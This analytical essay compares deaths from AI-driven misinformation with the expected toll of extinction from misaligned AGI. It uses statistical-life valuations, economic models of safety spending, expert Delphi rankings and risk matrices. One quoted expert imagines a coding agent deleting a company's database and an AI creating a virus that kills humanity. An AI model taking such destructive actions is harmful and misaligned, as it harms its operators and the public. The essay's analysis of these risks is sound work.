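AI's overall effect on what people believe could lower the risk. Chatbots reject election conspiracies, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots persuaded people to give up conspiracy beliefs. If chatbots did this on a large enough scale, people might be better prepared for an emergency than without AI, despite more fake videos in circulation. Δ*p* would then be negative for AI as a whole, although the fakes alone would still add to the risk.

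## Putting both harms on one scale of cost

The two harms can be compared by expected deaths, since a false story about a vaccine can kill people and so could a misaligned AGI. The deaths can also be converted into money, as governments do when they decide how much to spend on safer roads. Several researchers have made such calculations for AI catastrophe. Two of them count only people now alive, so their results do not depend on the vast numbers in the argument from future generations.

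### The price of a small risk

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, researchers can estimate it by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as buying bicycle helmets or demanding higher wages to service nuclear reactors. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

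The standard figure of $10 million a life is meant for small risks and becomes less reliable as the risk grows. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual US economic output per person, about $85,000. Avoiding a 50 percent chance would be worth $5 million, which hardly anyone could pay, though few people would accept that risk for $5 million either. For large risks, the standard figure may be too high or too low, depending on whether people are paying to avoid the risk or being paid to take it.

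### A 1 percent chance per decade

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent, which leaves a 17 percent chance of at least one. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85 percent per decade. Because the world has fewer than nine billion people, each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five-ninths of that figure. After a small reduction for people who die of something else first, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying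 in a car accident.

AI alone accounts for about 0.6 percentage points of this. That figure is uncertain. It may be too high, because Ord's 10 percent includes futures in which humanity permanently loses control but most people survive. It would be too low if a misaligned AGI killed everyone instead of five-ninths of people.

Shulman and Thornley then estimate that a package of measures against all three dangers would cost up to $400 billion over ten years. They assume, conservatively in their view, that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 330 million, that would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its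 price even counting only their benefit. Under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Most of that money would go to detecting and stopping pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI, so the result for the whole package is weak evidence about the AI work. At the same prices, and counting only the benefits to Americans alive today, the AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.0019 percentage points, or about one in 52,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody has measured whether any programme of AI safety research would achieve it.

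### How much of a society's income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) works out what share of its income a society should spend on reducing that risk. Jones imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption, *c*, and safety, *x*. The person enjoys the consumption now and, with probability 1 − *δ*, survives to enjoy the rest of life, which has value *V*. Spending more on safety lowers *δ*, the probability of extinction.

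The best division is the one at which another dollar would do equal good either way. If *u*′ is the well-being that a further dollar of consumption brings, and *r* is the amount by which a further dollar of safety lowers *δ*, this means

*u*′ = *r* × *V*.

Multiplying both sides by *x*, dividing by *u*′ × *c*, and then multiplying and dividing the right-hand side by *δ* gives

*x*/*c* = (*r* × *x*/*δ*) × *δ* × *V*/(*u*′ × *c*).

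In words, spending divided by consumption equals effectiveness times risk times the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. Jones takes the risk to be 1 percent over the next two decades. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. The result is

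0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

In the full model, Jones assumes that the danger comes at the end of ten years, that spending could remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives the other results in the table.

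| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Future people also count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend on safety is zero when even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's model, this happens if the risk is only 0.1 percent, or if spending is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, the best amount was zero in 33.1 percent of cases and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent.

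These shares are hard to reconcile with the dollar value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years uses 1.58 years of income. That is about $88,000 per person, even if income is only the $56,000 a year that an American consumes. In return, each person's chance of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch arises because the model in Jones's March 2025 draft expresses the value of life in years of consumption and compares it with one year of safety spending, although the spending continues for ten.

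If the model counts the cost of all ten years, the cost is ten times as high, and the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. The best amount is then 15.8 percent for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and 8.3 percent for someone who puts it at 5 percent. So Jones's headline figure still roughly holds for people who agree with Evan Hubinger, but not for people who think the risk is 1 percent. Jones's published chapter keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

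The same correction applies to the simpler formula and changes its result from 1.8 percent of consumption to 0.18 percent a year over ten years. That is still about $100 a year per American, or $33 billion a year in total. Shulman and Thornley put current spending on catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, though their figure rests partly on estimates for 2020 and is probably too low now.

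### How much risk to accept in exchange for growth

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner choosing between a world without an AI takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, and a gamble on AI. The gamble either raises consumption growth to 30 percent a year forever or kills everyone at once. They calculate the highest chance of extinction at which the planner would still gamble.

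The highest risk the planner accepts depends almost entirely on risk aversion, which in the model measures how quickly extra consumption stops adding to well-being. At the preferred value of 1.5, the limit is 0.28 percent. It rises to 45 percent at a value of 1 and falls to about 0.001 percent at 2. Economists have published estimates of risk aversion across most of the range from 1 to 2.

Their limit of 0.28 percent also depends on a less visible assumption about how far people's consumption exceeds the minimum that keeps them alive. When risk aversion is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, and people get closer to it as their consumption rises above that minimum. The figures in the paper imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which puts them at 99.5 percent of the ceiling, so growth can add almost nothing to their well-being. If they consumed 50 times the minimum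 instead, the same formula would give a limit of nearly 9 percent.

Growiec and Prettner also find that, with risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because, at a growth rate of 30 percent, people who gave up that share would be back at today's consumption within seven years and vastly richer after that. The calculation also has no end date, so it includes people not yet born, whom Jones's baseline leaves out. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their model supports this under a wide range of assumptions, but its exact percentages should carry little weight.

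They remark that people may be more willing to risk their own lives than to risk the whole species, because a species can replace the individuals who die. If so, adding up eight billion statistical lives, as every calculation in this section does, undervalues what extinction would destroy, even for someone who ignores the distant future.

### Where misinformation breaks even

No one has an agreed worldwide death toll for misinformation, so the following comparison is only an illustration. Suppose misinformation kills 500,000 people a year, or 5 million over ten years. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion. The two expected tolls are equal when the chance of extinction during the decade is

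5 million / 8.2 billion = 0.061%,

or about one in 1,600. The value of a statistical life plays no part in this, because it multiplies both sides.

The Canadian panel's estimate for 2021, the best measurement available, corresponds to about 590,000 deaths worldwide. The table shows how the break-even point changes with this figure.

| Deaths from misinformation | Total over ten years | Break-even chance of extinction |
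|---|---|---|
| 500,000 every year | 5 million | 0.061% |
| Canada's 2021 toll, worldwide, every year | 5.9 million | 0.072% |
| The same toll in one pandemic per decade | 590,000 | 0.0072% |
| AI's share of that, if it is a tenth | 59,000 | 0.0007% |

The row with one pandemic per decade fits the evidence best, because the conditions of 2021 were unusual. That row leaves out deaths from other false beliefs, which nobody has added up.

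Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance that AI causes extinction is about 0.05 percent per decade, and the AI experts' 3 percent is about 0.4 percent per decade. If misinformation kills 500,000 people every year, it is a slightly greater harm than extinction on the superforecasters' estimate, but extinction is several times greater on the AI experts' estimate. If misinformation kills 590,000 people once a decade, extinction is the greater harm on both estimates. Someone who thinks misinformation is the greater harm over the next ten years must therefore assume either a much higher death toll than anyone has measured or a lower chance of extinction than even the superforecasters gave.

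Counting deaths rather than years of life lost gives misinformation a little more weight. In the catastrophe in Shulman and Thornley's calculations, each American who died would lose about 44 years of life on average, whereas COVID-19 mostly killed older people. If misinformation's victims lost ten years each, the break-even point would fall from 0.061 percent to 0.014 percent. Medical costs hardly matter. In the Canadian estimate, hospital care cost about US$240 million, while the 2,800 deaths, at the American price of $14.2 million each, come to about $40 billion. The comparison leaves out any chance that misinformation helps cause a collapse, which could outweigh the direct deaths.

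Research on another technology also found that the result depends on forecasts. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighed the benefits of faster science against the risk that it would help people make new viruses. The harm from deadly but survivable pandemics did not outweigh the benefits. Once Clancy included the end of civilization, the result depended on whose forecasts were used, because the specialists' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction was 140 times the superforecasters'. With the specialists' figures, in one version of the model, faster science was a mistake if the future was valued at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, that threshold was far higher.

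### What the next budget would achieve

The next budget should go where it would save the most lives, even if the other harm has a much larger total. Suppose a government can spend a sum on either reducing misinformation or AI safety. If spending it on misinformation would cut the 5 million deaths over the decade by 1 percent, it would save 50,000 lives. If spending it on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it would save 82,000 lives on average, so AI safety would be the better use. But if the AI safety work were half as effective, it would save only 41,000, and the money should go to reducing misinformation.

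This calculation uses the amount by which the budget reduces the risk, not the size of the risk itself. Two people who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and 0.1 percent should therefore make the same choice if they agree on the reduction. Their estimates still matter indirectly, because a larger risk may offer more chances to reduce it. The decision depends on whether the budget lowers the risk by more than 0.0006 percentage points, or one in 164,000. No experiment could detect so small a difference, whereas a trial could show whether a campaign against a vaccine rumour changed how many people got vaccinated.

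The answer can also change as the money is spent, because each measure against a danger often leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered virus that has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and better detection would halve the second. The first measure adopted would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, and the second by only a quarter of a point. If AI safety measures overlap in this way, a government could be right to fund the best of them first and then turn to misinformation.

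### When effectiveness is a guess

Jones's formula and full model give different answers for the same 1 percent risk, even when both include the cost of all ten years. The formula justifies spending 0.18 percent of consumption a year, while the full model justifies no spending. They differ because they rest on different assumptions about the first dollars spent. The formula uses a constant effectiveness of 0.01, so doubling a tiny budget lowers the risk by the same proportion as doubling a huge one, which makes the first projects extremely good value. In the full model, the first dollars save lives at about $16 million each, which is too expensive to justify. The formula may well be closer to the truth, since a new field usually has some cheap and useful work to do, but neither assumption comes from data.

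The threat itself is also an input to the formula. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Someone who doubts this can put in a lower risk, but the formula can't be used to work out how much lower it should be.

An older dispute shows how easily such inputs can decide the result. The judge Richard Posner asked whether a particle collider on Long Island was worth the tiny chance that it would destroy the Earth. He put the benefits at $2.1 billion, the costs at $1.7 billion, the chance of disaster at one in a million over ten years and the loss at $500 trillion. The expected loss was therefore $500 million, which exceeded the collider's net benefit of $400 million by $100 million.

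Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, repeated Posner's calculation with inputs that seemed just as reasonable, raising the yearly benefit from $250 million to $350 million and lowering the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. The collider then had a net benefit of $1.1 billion. Posner had chosen $50,000, a hundredth of the usual figure at the time, because he thought people would pay proportionately less to avoid extremely small risks. Johnson objected that a death is no less bad because it was unlikely. At the usual $5 million a life, the expected loss would be about $30 billion, more than any plausible benefit.

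The collider's costs and benefits were nearly equal, so small changes were enough to reverse the result. In Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate, the benefits are 20 times the costs, so they would still exceed the costs if any one input were wrong by a factor of ten. But the estimated effect of AI safety research could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, in either direction.

### Later deaths and future people

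American agencies usually discount costs and benefits that come later, partly because money not spent today could earn a return and partly because people prefer to have good things sooner. Discounting changes the comparison with misinformation only a little over ten years, but a lot over fifty. The table shows the break-even chance of extinction, assuming that misinformation kills 500,000 people every year and that extinction, if it happens, comes at the end of the period.

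| Yearly discount rate | Ten years | Fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.061% | 0.30% |
| 3% | 0.070% | 0.69% |
| 7% | 0.084% | 2.5% |

Someone who expects AGI within a decade can therefore almost ignore discounting. For someone who expects it in fifty years, a rate of 7 percent raises the break-even point about eightfold. That is a large effect to base on a rate that agencies chose mainly for regulations such as those on roads and power stations. A preference for having things sooner is also a weak reason to value a death in 2076 at a thirtieth of a death today.

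Ignoring people not yet born is also a choice, one that Shulman and Thornley recommend to governments for political reasons. If a government treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss, it would have to accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. It might build self-sufficient underground colonies and pay scientists to avoid slightly risky research, funding this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would reject this, and Shulman and Thornley see both moral and practical objections to imposing it on them.

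They argue that little would be lost, because the measures that reduce existential risk most are cheap enough to pass ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This is plausible while government spending is so low, though it depends on their judgement of how quickly the returns diminish. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can also undervalue a measure. On their most cautious assumptions, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth only $646 billion to the United States. The country would therefore turn it down, even though a group of countries would be right to share the cost.

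### When the extremes dominate

The economist Martin Weitzman found a deeper problem with expected harm while studying climate change. Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a 10 percent chance, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it one-fifth as likely. The $1 trillion loss then adds $100 billion to the expected total, the $10 trillion loss $200 billion, and the $100 trillion loss $400 billion. Each rarer, larger disaster adds twice as much as the one before it, so the total grows without limit.

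In the model in Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the probability of a disaster falls more slowly than its harm rises. Weitzman showed that this is hard to avoid when people have to learn about extreme events from limited experience. They do not know how widely outcomes can vary, and that uncertainty makes extremes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. He called the result the "dismal theorem".

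An analyst can get a finite total by ignoring losses above some cutoff, but the total depends on the cutoff. In the example above, stopping at $100 trillion gives $700 billion, and stopping one step later gives $1.5 trillion. Weitzman thought the only legitimate way to avoid this problem was to have strong grounds for believing that the damage had a limit.

Counting only people now alive limits the deaths from any catastrophe to 8.2 billion. This limit is why the calculations above give finite answers, but it comes from a decision about who counts, not from evidence about AI. Including the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives that Bostrom estimates would raise it more than a millionfold. The direct deaths from misinformation have a much lower limit, so their total is less sensitive to rare extremes. But if misinformation could lead to an irreversible collapse, its total would be sensitive to them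 too.

### Harms without a price

Much of the harm people fear from misinformation is not death and has no market price. People worry that voters will choose leaders based on lies, or that nobody will believe a true warning.

Shulman and Thornley discuss estimating such a price by asking what people would pay to uphold a moral commitment. When the US Department of Justice weighed the cost of making buildings accessible, it similarly considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay so that wheelchair users could get in. If each American would pay $100 a year to keep elections free of fabricated videos, the total would be $33 billion a year, or the value of about 2,300 statistical lives.

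Willingness to pay is a poor measure of harm to democracy. Rich people can offer more than poor people, although each has one vote. People who believe a false story would pay nothing to be rid of it, and some would pay to keep it. People may also offer less to protect elections if misinformation has already lowered their trust in them.

Damage to trust and democracy can be weighed against deaths without putting a price on it. Suppose the chance of extinction over the decade is 0.1 percent, and misinformation directly kills 5 million people. Extinction then accounts for 3.2 million more expected deaths than misinformation, or about one for every 2,600 people alive. Misinformation is the greater harm if its damage to trust and democracy is worse, for the average person, than an extra one-in-2,600 chance of dying. Many people have taken much larger risks for the right to vote, so the claim isn't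 absurd, but AI-made falsehoods would have to damage democracy a good deal to be comparable with losing it. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent, the damage would have to be as bad as an extra chance of dying of nearly 1 percent, which is much harder to believe.

### Choosing without probabilities

Some people think the probabilities are too uncertain to multiply by. They can instead choose the option with the best worst case, a rule philosophers call maximin, or they can minimize regret, the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. The table applies both rules to the earlier budget, assuming that AI safety research either does nothing or lowers the risk of extinction by 0.005 percentage points.

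| Budget goes to | Lives saved if safety research fails | Lives saved on average if it works | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 50,000 | 50,000 | 360,000 |
| AI safety | 0 | 410,000 | 50,000 |

Maximin favours fighting misinformation, because spending the money there saves 50,000 lives whatever happens. Minimizing the largest regret favours AI safety. The maximin result depends on what counts as the worst case. If it means the worst that can happen to the world, instead of the fewest lives the budget can save, the worst case is extinction however the money is spent, and maximin can't rank the two options.

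Neither rule requires an estimate of how likely AI safety research is to work, but minimizing regret still requires an estimate of how much it could achieve. If it could lower the risk by at most 0.001 percentage points, the largest regret is 32,000 lives for choosing work on misinformation and 50,000 for choosing AI safety, and both rules favour work on misinformation.

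## What expert rankings of AI risks measure

People who distrust such calculations can ask experts to rank the risks instead. In the most detailed ranking so far, false information came fifth among 24 risks from AI, while misalignment was outside the top five. The same experts gave misalignment the higher chance of causing a catastrophe, even though their ranking seems to make false information the greater danger for the next few years.

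### A study of 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about the harm each risk might do by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

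For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear in the table.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
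| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy |

When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it at the highest severity level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland. A wave of fraud that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic.

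MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, explains how the researchers turned these answers into a mean severity. They multiplied the number of each level by its probability and added the results. For example, if experts gave the five levels 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent, the mean severity would be

0.1 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 3.

The next table shows the five risks with the highest scores if governments and companies take no new precautions, with misalignment added for comparison.

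| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |
| Misalignment | Not in the top five | About 17% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapon design, whether a person or the AI system itself misuses them. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers that leads them to release unsafe systems. The figure for misalignment comes from a second set of answers, in which experts assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misalignment was 8 percentage points lower under this assumption, at 9 percent, which implies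 about 17 percent without the precautions.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Even with precautions, five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The experts thought AI users and the public were the most vulnerable. They held governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for nearly every risk, so largely the same institutions would have to deal with both false information and misalignment.

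### Different orders from the same experts

Experts give false information a higher mean severity than misalignment, but they give misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe, by about four percentage points. Neither lead is secure, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth on mean severity, and the 95 percent confidence interval for false information's chance of catastrophe (8.9 to 18.1 percent) includes misalignment's 17 percent.

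Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to choose the three risks that concerned them most. If the choices had been spread evenly, 12.5 percent of experts would have chosen each risk. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), followed by power centralization (23.5 percent), disinformation and influence (22.1 percent), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 percent each). False information was not among the five most common choices.

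The experts may still have been concerned about misinformation, because the study divides it among three categories. "False information" covers falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, such as a chatbot's mistakes. "Disinformation and influence" covers deliberate campaigns, along with surveillance and censorship. "Loss of consensus reality" refers to personalized falsehoods leaving people without shared facts to argue from. Where misinformation ranks therefore depends on the category as well as the measure.

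When experts disagree about a risk, it can have a lower mean but a higher chance of catastrophe, and comments from the study suggest that this happened with misalignment. Some experts found the risk implausible because they thought AI systems had no goals of their own, while others thought it could become catastrophic very quickly. If sceptics put their points on the lowest levels and worried experts put theirs on the highest, the mean falls in between while the chance of catastrophe stays high. The average can also differ from every expert's opinion. If half the experts said 2 percent and the other half 32 percent, the average would be 17 percent.

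### A scale that stops at one million deaths

The top level has no upper limit, so human extinction gets the same score of 5 as a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. For example, they suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The financial threshold is especially low. At the US value of $14.2 million per statistical life, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 lives, so the threshold for deaths is about 140 times as high as the financial one.

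The experts had very different events in mind when they used the top level. One who rated false information wrote that scams cost Australia alone about $10 billion a year and put worldwide losses well above "the catastrophic $20B level", presumably because $20 billion a year comes to $100 billion over five years. Another, who rated misalignment, began with a coding agent that deletes a company's database, then imagined an AI system whose laboratory experiments create a virus that kills humanity. The scams and the virus both count as a 5. A third expert seems to have noticed the problem, suggesting that "we may need a higher category of impact than catastrophic".

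Because the severity scale is capped, even a considerable chance of extinction hardly affects the ranking. Moving one percentage point of probability from the lowest level to the highest raises a risk's mean severity by 0.04. An extra 1 percent chance that everyone dies by 2030, which amounts to 82 million expected deaths, would raise that mean by less than the gap between first and fifth place.

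Two hypothetical risks make the effect easier to see. Their chances of catastrophe are close to the study's figures for false information and misalignment, but their other numbers are made up.

| Level | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 5% | 15% |
| Minor | 10% | 20% |
| Substantial | 35% | 25% |
| Severe | 37% | 23% |
| Catastrophic | 13% | 17% |
| Mean severity | 3.43 | 3.07 |

By mean severity, A is clearly the greater risk. Now suppose that A could kill at most 10 million people, while one in a hundred of B's catastrophes would be extinction. B's expected deaths from extinction alone are

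0.17 × 0.01 × 8.2 billion = about 14 million.

A's expected deaths are at most

(0.13 × 10 million) + (0.37 × 1 million) = about 1.7 million,

plus a few dozen from the substantial level. This assumes that every catastrophe kills 10 million people and every severe outcome kills a million, so the true figure would probably be lower. B is at least eight times as deadly as A despite its lower score, and it would still be deadlier if only one in 800 of its catastrophes were extinction.

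The result depends on the assumption that A cannot cause extinction. If one in a hundred of A's catastrophes also led to a collapse that killed everyone, its expected deaths would rise to about 12 million, not far below B's. The Delphi study's scale did not separate extinction from other catastrophes, so its results cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth for false information. It would have helped to ask experts how much of their answer for the top level reflected extinction. The public's ratings of impact in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had a similar ceiling.

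### Whose judgement the scores reflect

Saeri and colleagues recruited some experts by invitation and others through a public form where people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Only nine participants said they worked for a leading AI company. The participants answered before the break-ins of 2026, which might have changed some of their minds in either direction.

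Experts rated only risks in their own fields, except when asked about their top concerns. They included 71 people with expertise in false information and 125 with expertise in misalignment, so the two scores come from different, though partly overlapping, groups. People who study a danger probably think it matters, and if one group worries more about its subject than the other does, the ranking will partly reflect that difference. A risk's rank can depend heavily on the method. Overreliance on AI was the eighth most common top concern when everyone chose from the full list, but it ranked twentieth by mean severity.

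The categories also overlap. If a misaligned AGI designed and used a weapon, the event would fit under both misalignment and dangerous capabilities, because the definition of dangerous capabilities includes harm from misaligned systems. The experts in the study gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophe, so misalignment's rank may understate how much they worried about misaligned AI. The score for false information would overstate their worry about false information if other experts counted scams under it, because fraud has its own category.

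Combining the probabilities is unsafe because a single disaster could count under several headings. If the 18 risks with at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent or more. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against this kind of calculation. The experts did not estimate a combined probability.

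Even the individual probabilities are far higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Part of the difference comes from how "catastrophe" is defined. In one tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, which is much less likely than a $100 billion loss. But definitions may not explain the whole difference, since specialists have tended to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters have, even when both answered the same question.

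Saeri and colleagues reply that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That is a loose standard, because a factor of ten either side of 20 percent covers every probability from 2 to 100 percent. The forecast they cite is also about a different event, in which AI causes 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

The study did not measure tractability either. The answers that assumed new precautions come closest. They imply that the precautions would roughly halve the chance of catastrophe from misalignment and reduce the chance from false information to between 5 and 10 percent. However, the researchers described the precautions in one sentence, so each expert could imagine different ones at a different cost. A risk with a higher starting probability can also fall by more percentage points. A government could not use these figures to work out what spending another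 million dollars would achieve.

### How a longer horizon changes the order

The study ends in 2030, so it leaves out much of the danger for anyone who expects AGI after that. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks the same risks over different periods. Its survey of leaders and experts covers 33 global risks of all kinds, including misinformation and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) reports that adverse AI outcomes ranked below the top ten over the two-year period.

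| Period | What determines the rank | Misinformation and disinformation | Adverse outcomes of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Share of respondents who selected the risk | 5th | 8th |
| Next two years | Severity | 2nd | 30th |
| Next ten years | Severity | 4th | 5th |

AI ranks 25 places higher on the ten-year list than on the two-year list, the largest rise of any risk, according to the World Economic Forum. Misinformation ranks two places lower on the ten-year list but is still just ahead of AI. A person who expected AGI in 2032 would rank the risks in a similar way.

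The rise does not directly measure concern about misalignment, though, because "adverse outcomes of AI" could also include mass unemployment or misuse by criminals. Much of the misinformation that worried respondents may have nothing to do with AI. Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are, so the risks in fourth and fifth place could have almost identical scores or very different ones.

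AI ranks eighth for 2026 but 30th over two years, probably because the two lists measure risk differently. For 2026, the World Economic Forum counted how many respondents selected each risk, and 4 percent was enough for eighth place. A small group of very worried people can put a risk high on such a list, but has much less influence on a severity score that all respondents help determine. The 2026 and ten-year lists therefore differ in both time horizon and measure.

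### Grids of likelihood and impact

Organizations often place risks on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Sætra and Danaher proposed one for AI, and MIT FutureTech has published a similar chart showing the Delphi results. The MIT FutureTech chart plots mean severity against the chance of at least substantial harm, a level that begins with a single casualty. MIT FutureTech describes risks in the upper right as "requiring immediate attention".

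In the invented example, risk A has an 85 percent chance of causing at least substantial harm, compared with 65 percent for risk B. A is therefore further towards the upper right on both measures, even though its expected death toll is at most about an eighth of B's.

Many grids also divide likelihood into a few broad bands. Suppose an agency gives 1 point for a likelihood below 1 percent, 2 for 1 to 10 percent, 3 for 10 to 50 percent and 4 for anything higher. It then scores impact using the Delphi levels and multiplies the two scores.

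| Event | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 10,000 deaths | 4 | 4 | 16 | 6,000 |
| 2% chance of 2 million deaths | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40,000 |
| 9% chance of 8.2 billion deaths | 2 | 5 | 10 | 738 million |

The event with the fewest expected deaths gets the highest score. The other two get the same score, although one has more than 18,000 times as many expected deaths as the other.

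Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, examined these faults mathematically in 2008. He showed that a grid can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when the more likely risks are less severe. Misinformation and misaligned AGI fit this pattern.

A risk with many possible outcomes also has no clear place on a grid. Misinformation about vaccines is almost certain to mislead some people, could kill thousands in a pandemic and has a small chance of contributing to a collapse. Each outcome belongs in a different cell, so whoever fills in the grid can make misinformation look trivial or catastrophic by choosing which outcome to rate. The grid also leaves out the cost and effect of possible remedies.

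The agency could solve some of these problems by making each step in likelihood or impact stand for a tenfold increase, and by adding the steps instead of multiplying them. Its scores would then rise and fall with expected deaths. A million deaths would be at step 6 and human extinction almost at step 10. The Delphi scale stops nearly four steps short of extinction, so both would get the same impact rating.

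### Sorting risks by urgency and consequence

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, groups risks by type of response instead of scoring them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the three people who led the work, also co-wrote the 2019 paper that called it a mistake to treat near-term and long-term concerns as disconnected.

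The report sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it can spread and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether people could reverse it.

| Situation | Main response |
|---|---|
| Urgent, with localized effects | Contain the harm quickly by sharing reports, warning people and helping victims |
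| Gradual, with widespread effects | Monitor the effects over a long period and adjust how people use AI |
| Urgent, with widespread effects that are hard to reverse | Test systems before deployment and keep the means to take control or shut them down |
| Less urgent, with localized effects that are easy to correct | Use routine checks and periodic reviews |

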